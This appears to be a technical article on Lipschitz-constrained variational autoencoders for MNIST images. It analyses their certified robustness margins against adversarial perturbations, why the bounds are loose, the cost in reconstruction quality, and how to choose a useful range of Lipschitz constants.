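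The decoder's constant, a, therefore matters slightly more than the encoder's, b. With a = 2.5 and b = 10, the margin is 0.23 at ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and 0.22 at ‖σ‖ = 0.25. Swapping the two constants keeps their product the same but lowers the margins to 0.21 and 0.11. Part of this difference depends on the units of the code. Doubling the code's scale would double b and σ, halve a, and leave the margin unchanged.

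Certificates for classifiers have a similar form. In Brau and colleagues' certificate, the certified distance is the gap between the classifier's two highest class scores, divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the scores. That gap differs between inputs, so the user has to run the classifier on each input to find its certified distance, and training can enlarge the gaps. A VAE has no such gap. The user sets r, and pixel values have a fixed range, so for a given r, ε and noise level, the constants alone determine the certified margin.

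The role of the noise in Theorem 3 is the opposite of its role in the earlier result of Camuto and colleagues. Their approximate lower bound on the margin is

min σᵢ(x) · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

where p is the probability that the unperturbed reconstruction stays within r of the reconstruction of the mean code, Φ⁻¹ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, and ‖J‖ measures the slope of the encoder mean at x. More noise raises the first factor, although it also tends to lower p. The difference comes from what each proof assumes about the decoder. Camuto and colleagues allowed for a worst-case decoder whose output changes abruptly when the code crosses some boundary, and noise blurs such a boundary. A decoder with a small Lipschitz constant has no abrupt changes, so noise only uses up part of the tolerance. When Barrett and colleagues varied ‖σ‖ in trained models, it had little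 effect on the margins they estimated by attack, compared with the effect of the Lipschitz constants.

### What a certified margin of 0.22 guarantees

An attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.22 can change one pixel of an MNIST digit by 22 percent of the range from black to white, or every pixel by about 2 of the 255 steps in that range. Neither change would be easy to see. The margin of 0.05 at M = 10 allows a change of about half a step in every pixel, slightly less than the largest error that rounding to whole steps can introduce.

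The tolerance on the output is far larger. Across 784 pixels, r = 8 allows a mean squared change of 64/784, or about 0.08 per pixel, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports Euclidean distances of 3.03 to 10.18 between MNIST's classes. Some images of different digits are therefore much less than 8 apart, and a reconstruction could change from one digit to another without violating the guarantee.

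A user who needs the digit to stay recognisable has to choose a smaller r. With r = 3, just under the smallest distance between classes, the certified margin at M = 5 falls from 0.22 to 0.07, and at M = 10 it falls to 0.007. Even with this smaller r, the certificate does not ensure that the reconstruction shows the right digit. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where a certificate at a misclassified input only guarantees that the model also misclassifies nearby inputs.

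For perturbations just inside the margin, ε = 0.5 permits failure on almost half of all passes, but the guarantee is much stronger for shorter perturbations. At M = 5 and a perturbation of 0.1, slightly under half the margin, the chi-square bound limits failure to about 1 pass in 1,200. An attacker who submitted that input ten times would have less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding even once.

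A user can also choose a higher ε from the start, in which case the chi-square bound is more useful than Markov's inequality. At M = 5 with r = 8, raising ε to 0.9 lowers Markov's margin to 0.09 but the chi-square margin only to 0.16. At ε = 0.99, Markov's inequality certifies no margin, while the chi-square bound still certifies 0.13. Near-certainty therefore reduces the certified margin by a little over 40 percent from its value at ε = 0.5.

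Risse and colleagues warn against comparing models at a single setting. They ranked five CIFAR-10 classifiers by error under attack at three attack budgets and got three different orders. By contrast, if two Lipschitz-VAEs have the same code length and the same noise, Theorem 3 gives the one with smaller constants a certified margin at least as large as the other's for every r and ε. The theorem does not guarantee this ordering for margins estimated by attack.

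### Where the certificate is loose

Barrett and colleagues found in their experiments that every margin estimated by attack was larger than the certified margin, often much larger. Part of that gap may come from attacks that missed the worst perturbation. The rest comes from steps in the proof that overestimate what an attacker can do to the model.

In ordinary networks, multiplying the layers' constants is a large source of error. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) compared the product with better estimates for networks trained on MNIST. The networks used GroupSort with groups of two and had no constraint on their weights. For a two-layer network with 16 units per layer, the product was 23.5, and an exhaustive search showed that the true constant was no more than 22.0. For an 18-layer network with 128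 units per layer, the product was 74,167. A more accurate method based on convex optimisation lowered the bound to 24,271, and the steepest slope at 200,000 random inputs was 536.

Lipschitz-VAEs largely avoid this problem. Pauli and colleagues point out that when GroupSort is combined with weights that preserve the length of the gradient, the constant of 1 is exact. The encoder mean network of Barrett and colleagues is of this kind. At almost every input, there are ten independent directions in which a small perturbation δ moves the mean of the code by the full b‖δ‖, while a small perturbation perpendicular to all ten doesn't move it at all. Their decoder never narrows from one layer to the next, so before the final sigmoid it scales every small movement of the code by exactly a. A small perturbation can therefore change the decoder's output before the sigmoid by the full ab‖δ‖, which is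 the most that the two constants allow.

An attack does much more harm than random noise because only ten of the 784 directions in which an MNIST image can be perturbed affect the code. A random perturbation spreads over all 784, so it typically moves the code about a ninth as far as an attack of the same length.

Using Markov's inequality to bound the noise weakens the guarantee, because the inequality uses only the average squared distance and ignores the shape of the distribution. This is clearest when the noise shrinks to zero and the codes become fixed. The true guarantee at M = 5 is then r/(ab) = 0.32, but Markov's inequality with ε = 0.5 gives only 0.23, because it multiplies the result by √(1 − ε).

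The chi-square bound loses accuracy at a different step, where Barrett and colleagues replace each coordinate's variance with a bound on the total for all coordinates. If the noise is equal in all ten coordinates, this bound is twenty times the actual variance of each. Using the actual variance would raise the chi-square margin at M = 5 from 0.18 to 0.29, which is better than Markov's 0.22 and close to the limit of 0.32. The refinement takes one line of algebra, but it applies only when the designer has fixed the noise in each coordinate and not just its overall size.

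**The final sigmoid.** The largest avoidable loss comes from the last step of the decoder. With the sigmoid's constant corrected from 1 to ¼, a decoder built for M = 5 has a constant of at most 1.25. Neither Barrett and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues work out what this does to the certificate, but it only requires putting a = 1.25 into Theorem 3 and leaving b at 5. The code may now move by 8/1.25 = 6.4 before the reconstruction leaves the tolerance. Markov's inequality gives

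√( 0.5 × 6.4² − 0.04 ) / 5 = 0.90

and the chi-square bound gives 1.14. It overtakes Markov's because the noise is now small compared with the distance the code is allowed to move.

For the same trained network, the certified margin at M = 5 rises from 0.22 under the published formula to 1.14, about five times as large. For a perturbation spread evenly over the image, that is 10 steps per pixel instead of 2. At M = 10, the margin rises from 0.05 to 0.25. With the stricter tolerance of r = 3, the margin at M = 5 is 0.34 instead of 0.07.

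The sigmoid's slope reaches its maximum of ¼ only where the output is a mid-grey pixel. At brightness y the slope is y(1 − y), which is 0.09 at y = 0.1 and about 0.01 at y = 0.01. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so most pixels in a faithful reconstruction are near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid strongly damps any change in its input. A global certificate doesn't reflect this damping because it has to cover every code the decoder might receive. This is one likely reason why attacks on real digits need larger perturbations than the certificate suggests.

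Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often loose. They respond that Lipschitz constraints have given loose bounds in other settings too, and that some looseness may be unavoidable because a guarantee that holds before training and for every input is very strong. They recommend the method for cases where robustness must be certain, even if the guaranteed level is lower than the level seen in practice. This is a fair defence of the looseness that comes from covering every input, but not of the looseness that comes from the sigmoid's constant, which can be corrected without retraining or weakening any assumption.

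## Why does a smaller constant make reconstructions worse?

Lowering the Lipschitz constant shrinks the set of functions that training can choose from. Barrett and colleagues maximise the usual VAE objective over only the M-Lipschitz functions. Every function with a constant of at most 5 also has a constant of at most 10, so the best 10-Lipschitz VAE scores at least as well on this objective as the best 5-Lipschitz one. At M = 0, the decoder returns the same image for every code, so training can only find the one image that best fits the whole collection.

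This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size or cause. It applies only to the objective as a whole, so the reconstruction likelihood could rise as M falls if the KL penalty rose by more. It also doesn't cover images outside the training set, where a smoother model sometimes does better. The argument fits the networks of Barrett and colleagues only approximately. Their orthonormal weights make the decoder's steepness before the final sigmoid exactly M, so a decoder built for M = 10 can't exactly copy one built for M = 5.

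### Contraction

Suppose that the encoder adds no noise, and take two images a distance D apart. Their reconstructions are at most abD apart, where a and b are the constants of the decoder and the encoder mean. A path from the first image to its reconstruction, across to the second reconstruction and on to the second image must be at least D long. The two reconstruction errors, e₁ and e₂, therefore satisfy

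e₁ + e₂ ≥ (1 − ab) D

If ab is 0.5 and the images are 10 apart, the errors add up to at least 5 however the model is trained, so at least one error is 2.5 or more.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for data that lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. An autoencoder that reconstructs such data exactly must leave every small step along the surface unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1.

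Even a constant of 1 is very restrictive. For exact reconstruction, the codes of two images a distance D apart must be at least D/a apart, or the decoder could not separate them, and they can be at most bD apart. When ab = 1, these limits are equal, so the distance between any two codes must be exactly b times the distance between their images. Codes of ten numbers can't do this for twelve images that are all equally far from one another, because at most eleven points can be equally far apart in ten dimensions.

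Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST autoencoders with a total Lipschitz constant of 1 and compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, which also has a constant of 1. With codes of 32 numbers, PCA had a mean squared error of 0.0172 per pixel on the training images. Seven networks with more familiar designs had errors between 0.0172 and 0.0202, and the one that sorted its units in pairs, a form of GroupSort, matched PCA. A new design that passes each unit through both a sine and a cosine had an error of 0.0133. Across five code lengths, its error was 12 to 24 percent lower than PCA's.

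The architecture therefore determines part of the loss at a given constant. However, these figures don't translate directly into robustness margins, because each network used a distance norm learned during training, and a change of length 1 in that norm may be more or less than 1 in Euclidean distance.

Contraction does not explain the losses that Barrett and colleagues measured. They used constants of about 5 to 10, for which ab is between 25 and 100, so 1 − ab is negative and the bound allows perfect reconstructions. Including the final sigmoid's exact constant of ¼ lowers the product to between 6.25 and 25, still well above 1. If both constants equal M, the bound rules out perfect reconstructions only when M is below 2.

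The autoencoder can still contract in places, shrinking small differences between inputs, because the sigmoid flattens out towards black and white. At M = 5, this happens wherever every pixel of the reconstruction is below about 4 percent brightness or above about 96 percent.

### Contrast

The decoder's final sigmoid turns a value ℓ for each pixel into its brightness. A brightness of 50 percent corresponds to ℓ = 0, 90 percent to 2.2 and 99 percent to 4.6. The decoder therefore has to change ℓ a lot to make a pixel nearly black in one image and nearly white in another. The Lipschitz constraint limits the change in ℓ, taken over all pixels together, to at most M times the distance between the two images' codes.

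A worked case, offered as an illustration and not taken from a published experiment, shows how much this matters. Two images differ in 100 pixels, which are black in one and white in the other. The decoder renders these pixels at 10 percent and 90 percent brightness. Each pixel's ℓ then has to change by 4.39, and the whole set of values changes by √100 × 4.39 = 43.9. The codes must therefore be at least 43.9/M apart, which is 8.8 at M = 5 and 4.4 at M = 10. Other levels of contrast require these distances:

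| Brightness of the 100 pixels in the two images | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10% and 90% | 8.8 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 1% and 99% | 18.4 | 13.1 | 9.2 |

Two codes of ten numbers drawn from the prior, a unit Gaussian, are typically √20, or about 4.5, apart. At M = 10, 47 percent of such pairs are far enough apart for the decoder to render these pixels at 10 and 90 percent. The share falls to 3 percent at M = 7 and to about 1 pair in 34,000 at M = 5. A decoder with M = 5 whose codes stay close to the prior would typically render these pixels at 25 and 75 percent, as light and dark grey.

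The algorithm printed by Barrett and colleagues may make the limit even stricter, because it has no bias terms, the constants that an ordinary layer adds to each unit. Without them, a code of zero decodes to uniform mid-grey, and the length of the vector of ℓ values is exactly M times the length of the code. Even the background, which is black in nearly every digit, would need a code far from the origin. Setting every one of the 784 pixels to 10 or 90 percent brightness would take a code of length 12.3 at M = 5 and 6.2 at M = 10, while a code drawn from the prior typically has length 3.2. The trained networks may well have had biases that the printed algorithm omits.

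### Why grey pixels cost so much likelihood

The continuous Bernoulli likelihood penalises lost contrast more heavily than most measures of error. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, introduced it because many VAEs applied a formula for pixels that are strictly 0 or 1 to pixels that can take any value in between. For a decoder output λ and a true pixel value x, the probability density is

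p(x | λ) = C(λ) λˣ (1 − λ)¹⁻ˣ

The older formula omits C(λ), the factor that makes the total probability equal to 1. This factor is smallest at λ = 0.5 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0 or 1.

For a pixel that is fully black or fully white, and a decoder value ℓ with the right sign, the log likelihood simplifies to ln( |ℓ| / (1 − e^(−|ℓ|)) ). It is 0 for a mid-grey output, 0.50 when the output is 25 percent away from the true value, 0.90 when it is 10 percent away and 1.54 when it is 1 percent away. For large |ℓ| it grows like ln |ℓ|, so each doubling of ℓ adds about 0.69 per pixel. If the codes stay in place, halving M can halve every change in ℓ and lower the log likelihood by up to about 0.69 for each pixel that depends on the code.

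Lowering a black pixel's reconstruction from 10 percent to 1 percent brightness thus adds 0.63 to its log likelihood. The same change adds only 0.10 under the older formula and reduces the squared error by only 0.01. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham found that including C(λ) in training improved the VAE objective on MNIST by about 300 and gave visibly sharper samples. They also point out that λ is not the average pixel value under this distribution. For example, the average is 0.33 when λ = 0.1.

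A fall in this likelihood can therefore look more serious than the change in the picture. But the scoring explains only part of the quality loss. Xu and colleagues trained Lipschitz-VAEs to compare with their own robust VAE. On unaltered MNIST digits, the Lipschitz-VAEs had a reconstruction error of 0.0064, against 0.0043 for the robust VAE.

### What stops the codes from spreading

A less steep decoder can still produce full contrast if the codes are further apart, and the encoder's constant allows this. Images that differ completely in 100 pixels are 10 apart, so an encoder with b = 5 may place their codes up to 50 apart, far more than the 8.8 the decoder needs. If both constants equal M, the encoder in this example cannot place the codes far enough apart only when M is below about 2.1.

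The KL penalty discourages such distances because it includes the term ½‖μ‖² for a code with mean μ. For two codes at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, this term is 2.4 per code when they are 4.4 apart and 9.7 when they are 8.8 apart. Halving M doubles the distance required for the same contrast and so quadruples the term.

Encoder noise also takes up some of the space near the origin. If the codes as a whole match the prior, then in each coordinate the variance of the encoder's means plus the average noise variance equals 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the means have a variance of 0.75, and the typical distance between two of them falls from 4.5 to 3.9. With a standard deviation of 0.9, it falls to 1.9.

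A standard VAE can also tell images apart while keeping their means close together. It can reduce the noise so that the codes don't overlap, and its decoder can become steep enough to turn small differences between codes into full contrast. In the example with 100 pixels, codes 0.5 apart would need a decoder with a constant of 88 before the sigmoid, which an ordinary network can learn. In a Lipschitz-VAE, reducing the noise makes codes easier to distinguish but doesn't increase the contrast, which depends on the distance between the codes.

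Even without a built-in constraint, noise limits how steep a decoder becomes. *Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto and Willetts, 2022) shows this by splitting the expected squared error into the error of the average reconstruction and the variance that the noise causes around that average. A steep decoder magnifies the noise, which increases this variance. If a decoder output has Lipschitz constant L and the noise has standard deviations S, the output's variance is at most L²‖S‖², where ‖S‖ is the largest standard deviation if the noise is independent. Training can reduce the variance by making the decoder smoother, but the reconstructions then lose fine detail.

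Camuto and Willetts first trained small VAEs on a rapidly oscillating curve, with the noise fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. As the noise increased, the reconstructed curve lost its faster oscillations. In a second experiment, on photos of celebrities' faces, raising the noise from 1 to 2 made the reconstructions more alike and removed medium and fine detail. They call this effect a soft Lipschitz constraint because it lowers the networks' steepness without guaranteeing an upper limit.

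In the main MNIST comparison, by contrast, the noise directly adds little error. With M = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, it adds at most 5² × 0.1² = 0.25 to the squared error of an image, or 0.0003 per pixel. At this setting, the limited distance between codes is a more likely cause of poor reconstructions than the noise.

### Codes far outside the prior

Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs with two-dimensional codes to see how the constraint changes the code space, and plotted the Gaussian that the encoder produced for each MNIST image. The Lipschitz-VAEs' codes scattered far beyond the prior, while the standard VAE's codes clustered tightly around it.

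Barrett and colleagues offer an explanation that they label as speculation. A Lipschitz function is in some sense simpler than an unconstrained one, so the model may need to enlarge the code space to tell inputs apart. This raises the KL penalty, but the likelihood usually dominates the objective and may improve by more than the penalty rises.

The worked example supports this account. At M = 5, moving the two codes from 4.5 to 8.8 apart raises each image's KL penalty by about 7. The 100 pixels improve from 25 and 75 percent brightness to 10 and 90 percent, which raises the log likelihood by about 41. Spreading the codes therefore improves the training objective substantially.

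Barrett and colleagues tested their explanation by multiplying the KL penalty by a weight β greater than 1, as in a β-VAE. The code space shrank back towards the prior, as they had predicted. In the worked example, moving the codes outwards no longer improves the objective once β exceeds about 5.7. This test is weak evidence for the cause, however, because a heavier penalty on distance from the origin would pull the codes inwards whatever had spread them out.

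Another possible cause is the encoder, whose orthonormal weights stretch some directions in the input by exactly M. Two digits that lie 3 apart along one of these directions would receive codes 15 apart at M = 5 and 30 apart at M = 10, unless the sorting activation folded the space back on itself. The scatter should grow as M rises if this is the main cause, but as M falls if the main cause is the decoder's need for contrast. Measuring the scatter at several values of M would help separate the two explanations, but Barrett and colleagues present the effect only in plots.

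### The price of a heavier KL weight

In an ordinary VAE, changing the scale of the code space carries no penalty by itself. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, prove that a β-VAE with a Gaussian encoder and prior is equivalent to a standard VAE with rescaled codes and an added reward for encoder noise. Only the reward changes what the model learns, because the decoder can compensate for the rescaling, which divides the codes by √β. With β = 4, for example, the codes are half as large, and a decoder twice as steep produces the same images from them.

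If a Lipschitz-VAE's decoder is already as steep as its Lipschitz constant allows, it can't become steeper to compensate when the codes move closer together, so the reconstructions lose contrast. The heavier weight also favours noisier codes. Camuto and Willetts explain that the best standard deviation moves towards 1 as β rises. The remedy therefore loses some of the likelihood the model gained by spreading its codes. Barrett and colleagues give no figures for this loss.

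A designer can remove the second effect by fixing the noise before training, since β can then act only on the means.

### Sampling and interpolation

The scattered codes are a problem when a user generates new images by decoding random codes from the prior. If the training images' codes lie mostly elsewhere, the decoder receives codes unlike those it was trained on, and training hasn't ensured that these produce plausible digits. Barrett and colleagues identify this problem and recommend raising β to restore the overlap between the training images' codes and the prior. They also show samples from a decoder with a constant of 10 but don't score their quality.

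Restoring the overlap doesn't remove the limit on contrast. Even if the codes matched the prior perfectly, two random samples at M = 5 would typically be 4.5 apart, too close for a decoder to render 100 differing pixels with more contrast than about 25 versus 75 percent. Generating varied, sharp images requires a larger M or a wider prior. A wider prior lets the codes spread without a higher KL penalty, and it leaves the certified margin unchanged if a, b and the noise stay the same.

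Sampling can suffer when the decoder is either too steep or not steep enough. *Posterior collapse* is a failure in which the codes carry almost no information about the inputs. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) counters it by setting a minimum, rather than a maximum, on how much the decoder stretches distances between codes. In its image experiments, setting both of the method's constants to 1.5 gave the best loss of the settings tested, and was the only setting at which the model learned all ten classes. Higher values left the reconstructions much the same but made the samples worse.

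The second side effect concerns the codes between those of real images. Mathieu and colleagues describe how the code space becomes a look-up table when the codes of different images hardly overlap. Each image has its own entry, and nearby entries may have nothing in common. Barrett and colleagues warn that scattering the codes risks producing such a table, in which a code halfway between two images may have no meaning.

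The Lipschitz constraint limits the danger. In the look-up table of Mathieu and colleagues, similar images can have very different codes. But if two images are 0.1 apart, a Lipschitz encoder with M = 5 must give them codes at most 0.5 apart. The decoder's output also cannot jump from one image to another as the code changes.

The images decoded from codes between the two depend on how close the decoder is to its limit. In the worked example, suppose the codes are exactly 8.8 apart at M = 5, the minimum for the chosen contrast. The code halfway between them then has to produce the average of the two sets of ℓ values, because any other result would break the constraint on one side or the other. All 100 differing pixels come out at 50 percent grey, so the decoder produces a 7 and a 2 faintly superimposed rather than a digit with a shape halfway between them. Codes further apart would let it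 produce an intermediate shape, but would increase the KL penalty.

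## Where does the useful range of constants lie, and how is it found?

Barrett and colleagues trained and compared VAEs with different Lipschitz constants and found that the useful constants lay between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants hurt the model's general performance too much, and with larger ones the model behaved much like a standard VAE. The range depends on choices they held fixed, such as the code length and the prior, so a designer working with other data has to find a new one.

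### The experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The researchers used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The main models had codes of ten numbers, and each network had three layers with 512 hidden units. They labelled each model with one constant M and tried values such as 5, 7, 10 and 12. They compared these models with standard VAEs that had the same layer sizes. For MNIST, they measured the reconstruction likelihood on the whole test set, but estimated the robustness margin on only 25 randomly chosen images, with r = 8 and ε = 0.5 in the main comparison.

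On both collections, the estimated margin exceeded the certified margin for every image tested. A single estimate below the certified value would have exposed a mistake in the proof or the software. However, the certified margins were often so much smaller than the estimates that the test might have missed a moderate mistake.

A maximum damage attack with a budget of 3 distorted a standard VAE's reconstructions, while those of a Lipschitz-VAE held up. That budget is more than 13 times the published certified margin of 0.22 at M = 5, and 2.6 times the margin of 1.14 that follows from the sigmoid's exact constant.

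The average estimated margin rose each time M fell, as the theory predicts. It was also larger than the standard VAE's at every constant tried.

The encoder noise mattered much less. Barrett and colleagues fixed σ at several values for models with constants of 5, 7, 10 and 12, and the estimated margins hardly changed. Camuto and colleagues had found a clear effect in standard VAEs, where adding up to 1 to every standard deviation raised the margin. The results probably differ because noise during training makes a standard decoder smoother, as Camuto and Willetts showed, while a Lipschitz-VAE's decoder has a steepness of M before the final sigmoid regardless of the noise. The amount of noise may also contribute to the difference. With codes of 20 numbers, adding 1 to every standard deviation makes ‖σ‖ at least 4.5, compared with 0.1 in the main comparison of Lipschitz-VAEs.

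Finally, Barrett and colleagues plotted the average margin against the average reconstruction likelihood, with one point for each constant, and found a negative correlation. The plot combines two trends, since lowering M raises the margin and reduces the likelihood. It can't show whether a different design would achieve a larger margin at the same likelihood. Because the researchers present their results as plots without a table of values, the direction of each trend is clear, but not how much the likelihood falls for a given increase in margin.

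### Estimating a margin by repeated attack

To estimate a margin, the search starts with a large attack budget and lowers it until every attack fails. Camuto and colleagues started at a Euclidean length of 10 and used five random starting points. Barrett and colleagues use a version in which the starting budget, step size and number of attacks are all adjustable.

Suppose the step is 0.1 and the attacks on an image first fail at a budget of 3. The search tries 10.0, 9.9 and so on down to 3.0. Five attacks at each of these 71 budgets make 355 attacks per image, or nearly 9,000 for 25 images. This helps explain why the researchers measured so few images.

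The estimate can be too high because the search ends at the first budget where all the attacks fail. A harmful perturbation of length 2 also fits within a budget of 4, so a perfect attack that succeeds at 2 would also succeed at 4, but a real attack can fail at 4 and still succeed at 2. If all five runs at a budget of 4 get stuck, the search returns 4 and never tries 2. More starting points make this less likely.

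Weak gradients can also stall an attack. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues trace the problem to weight matrices with singular values close to zero. Orthonormal matrices have no such singular values, so a Lipschitz-VAE avoids this cause except in the input directions its encoder discards. The model's final sigmoid still weakens the gradient wherever a reconstruction is nearly black or white.

Their simplest remedy is to have the attacker maximise the distance between the two reconstructions multiplied by the distance between the two codes, rather than the reconstruction distance alone. When the decoder's gradient almost vanishes, the attacker can still follow the gradient of the code distance. An evaluator could run this attack alongside the usual one and keep the smaller of the two estimated margins.

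Weak gradients may inflate the estimated margins of standard VAEs more than those of Lipschitz-VAEs, because standard VAEs have unconstrained weights. If so, the true advantage of Lipschitz-VAEs is larger than the measured one. The bias is probably small for networks of this size, since the stronger attack of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues was only slightly more effective than earlier attacks against an undefended β-VAE.

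Random sampling can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose a perturbation leaves the reconstruction within r on 55 percent of passes, so the model is robust to it at ε = 0.5. With 100 sampled pairs of reconstructions, the measured share will be 50 percent or less about 18 percent of the time. If all five attacks find perturbations like this one, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one measured share is that low. The search then lowers the budget unnecessarily. Drawing more pairs reduces this error but doesn't correct for weak attacks.

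Despite these errors, estimated margins reflect how much harm an attack causes. Camuto and colleagues tested five separately trained networks on 25 inputs and found that larger estimated margins went with smaller relative falls in the original image's likelihood under a maximum damage attack.

### What fails at each end of the range

Barrett and colleagues give no numerical criterion for either end of the range. The limit on contrast offers an explanation for both.

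In the example of two images that differ in 100 pixels and whose codes are the typical 4.5 apart, a decoder needs a constant of 4.9 to render those pixels at 25 and 75 percent brightness, and 9.8 for 10 and 90 percent. These values are close to the ends of the published range. The match is partly luck, because the choice of 100 pixels was arbitrary, but it is consistent with the idea that the contrast a decoder can produce determines the range. When the constant M is below 5, the model can achieve good contrast only by spreading its codes far beyond the prior. Above 10, it can render most differences clearly without doing so, and raising M further improves the reconstructions less.

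When the designer uses a penalty instead of a built-in constraint, a large target constant can leave the network effectively unconstrained. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests nine targets from 0 to 1 on classifiers that compare each input with learned examples, using a training loss that penalizes exceeding the target. With a large target, the penalty became inactive. With smaller targets, more of the penalty remained at the end of training, and the paper warns that a small target may reduce accuracy.

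Raising the Lipschitz constant M makes a Lipschitz-VAE's decoder steeper whether or not the data require it, so the constraint never becomes inactive. Above the useful range, robustness therefore may not level off at the standard VAE's value, and with a large enough M, a Lipschitz-VAE could become easier to attack than a standard VAE.

### How far the results can be trusted

The trend in the margins is more certain than the exact ends of the range. The theory predicts the trend, and the researchers compared all models on the same 25 images, which removes much of the variation caused by some images being easier to attack. In the noise experiment, the error bars show variation between images, not between repeated training runs, so a small difference between two neighbouring constants could come from random initialisation.

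A sample of 25 images can also miss the most vulnerable ones. If one image in twenty had an unusually small margin, a random sample of 25 would include none of them 28 percent of the time. When an attacker can choose which image to alter, the average margin overstates the protection. Camuto and colleagues found some reassuring evidence in their β-VAEs, whose estimated margins varied fairly little across MNIST and had few extreme values. They did not test Lipschitz-VAEs, whose margins could vary more.

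The Lipschitz-VAEs differ from the standard VAEs in more than the Lipschitz constant. They used GroupSort and orthonormal weights, while the standard VAEs used ReLU and ordinary weights. An unconstrained VAE with GroupSort would have helped separate the effect of the constraint from that of the activation.

The data were also simple. Barrett and colleagues plotted likelihood against margin only for MNIST, and used Fashion-MNIST to check the certificate. Both datasets consist of 28 × 28 greyscale images, each showing one centred object, and all their networks were fully connected. Xu and colleagues later trained Lipschitz-VAEs with convolutional layers on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but they were comparing training methods and did not look for a useful range of constants.

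### Why five to ten is not a universal range

The numbers 5 and 10 depend on the units of the code. Suppose a designer multiplies every code by s and has the decoder divide by s before doing anything else. Every reconstruction stays the same, but the constants and the noise change:

b → sb,  a → a/s,  σ → sσ

The products ab and a‖σ‖ don't change, so the certified margin stays the same. To keep the training objective unchanged too, the designer must multiply the prior's standard deviation by s. A model with a = b = 7 and a prior of standard deviation 1 is thus the same model as one with a = 3.5, b = 14 and a prior of standard deviation 2. A useful range for a or b alone is therefore meaningful only for a given prior scale. Barrett and colleagues state that their range applies with a unit Gaussian prior.

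Similarly, Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing a classifier's scores by a temperature, a setting in their training loss, has the same effect as dividing its Lipschitz constant by that temperature. They therefore adjust only the constant.

Two models with the same product ab can reconstruct images differently because the prior fixes the scale. At ‖σ‖ = 0.1, setting a = 10 and b = 2.5 gives almost the same certified margin as a = b = 5, but the decoder can produce as much contrast between two codes as a model with M = 10. The encoder can still separate the codes far enough, since it can place two images that are 10 apart at codes up to 25 apart, and the example with 100 pixels requires a distance of only 4.4.

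By the scaling rule, this model is equivalent to one with a = b = 5 and a prior twice as wide. Its codes could therefore spread further relative to the prior at a lower KL penalty. Barrett and colleagues give a single constant for each model, so their results don't show how much an uneven split would improve the reconstructions. A designer could find out by training a few models with uneven splits.

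**Data scale.** The range also applies only to pixel values between 0 and 1. If inputs and outputs ran from 0 to 255 instead, an encoder constant of 5 would become about 0.02 and a decoder constant of 5 would become 1,275, but their product would still be 25. The tolerance r and the margin R would both be 255 times larger, so their ratio would not change.

Image size has a similar effect. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles all distances between images. To produce the same contrast between the same codes, the decoder then needs twice the constant, while the encoder needs only half. If both use the same constant, it has to double, which quadruples ab and reduces the certified margin, measured per pixel, to about a quarter. An uneven split avoids this loss, so it becomes more useful as images get larger.

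Two random codes of d numbers are typically √(2d) apart, or 4.5 for ten numbers and 8.9 for forty. If the model can use the extra coordinates, quadrupling the code length halves the decoder constant needed for a given contrast. In the example with 100 pixels, the range from 4.9 to 9.8 becomes 2.5 to 4.9. The real reduction may be smaller, because a VAE often leaves some coordinates almost unused. Longer codes can also carry more noise, since quadrupling the length doubles ‖σ‖ if each coordinate keeps the same standard deviation.

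Changing the robustness settings r or ε changes a trained model's margin but not its reconstructions. For a required certified margin, halving r halves the limit on ab, which lowers the largest shared constant by a factor of √2. A range that is useful at r = 8 may therefore contain no constant that meets a user's requirement at r = 3.

In another kind of task, the useful constants can be far smaller. *Neural-ESO* (2026) reports tests of a control system with a Lipschitz-constrained neural network. Under normal conditions, the average tracking error was 2.73 cm with a constant of 0.2, 0.71 cm with 0.5, 0.37 cm with 1.0 and 1.43 cm with 2.0. The smallest constant left the network unable to fit the task, and the largest made it too sensitive to noise. When conditions differed from those in training, a constant of 0.5 gave the lowest error, 0.63 cm, while 1.0 gave 1.53 cm. The best constant therefore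 depended on the conditions as well as the task, and testing only under normal conditions would have led a designer to choose 1.0.

### Choosing constants for a required margin

A designer can start from the robustness that users need and work back to the constants. When the noise is small and fixed, the certified margin from Markov's inequality is roughly r√(1 − ε)/(ab). To guarantee a margin of R, the constants must therefore satisfy

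ab ≤ r√(1 − ε) / R

This leads to the following procedure:

1. Choose r and ε from what users can tolerate, before training any model. The tolerance must be larger than the variation that the encoder noise causes on its own. For the certificate, this means r > 2a‖σ‖/√(1 − ε), or 1.4 with a = 5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.
2. Choose R from the largest perturbation an attacker is likely to use. In an MNIST image, changing every pixel by one of its 255 steps produces a perturbation of length 0.11.
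3. Calculate the limit on ab. If the two constants are equal, the largest permitted M is the square root of this limit.
4. Train models with constants on both sides of the limit, spaced by a constant ratio. A ratio of √2 is convenient because each step then halves the certified margin. A sweep might use 2.8, 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 and 16, together with an unconstrained model that has the same activation.
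5. Measure the reconstruction likelihood and the estimated margin of every model on images not used for training. Use the same images for all models, and train each model more than once if possible.
6. Discard the constants at both ends. At the lower end, the likelihood is little better than that of a decoder that returns one average image for every code. At the upper end, the likelihood has stopped improving or the margin is no better than the unconstrained model's.
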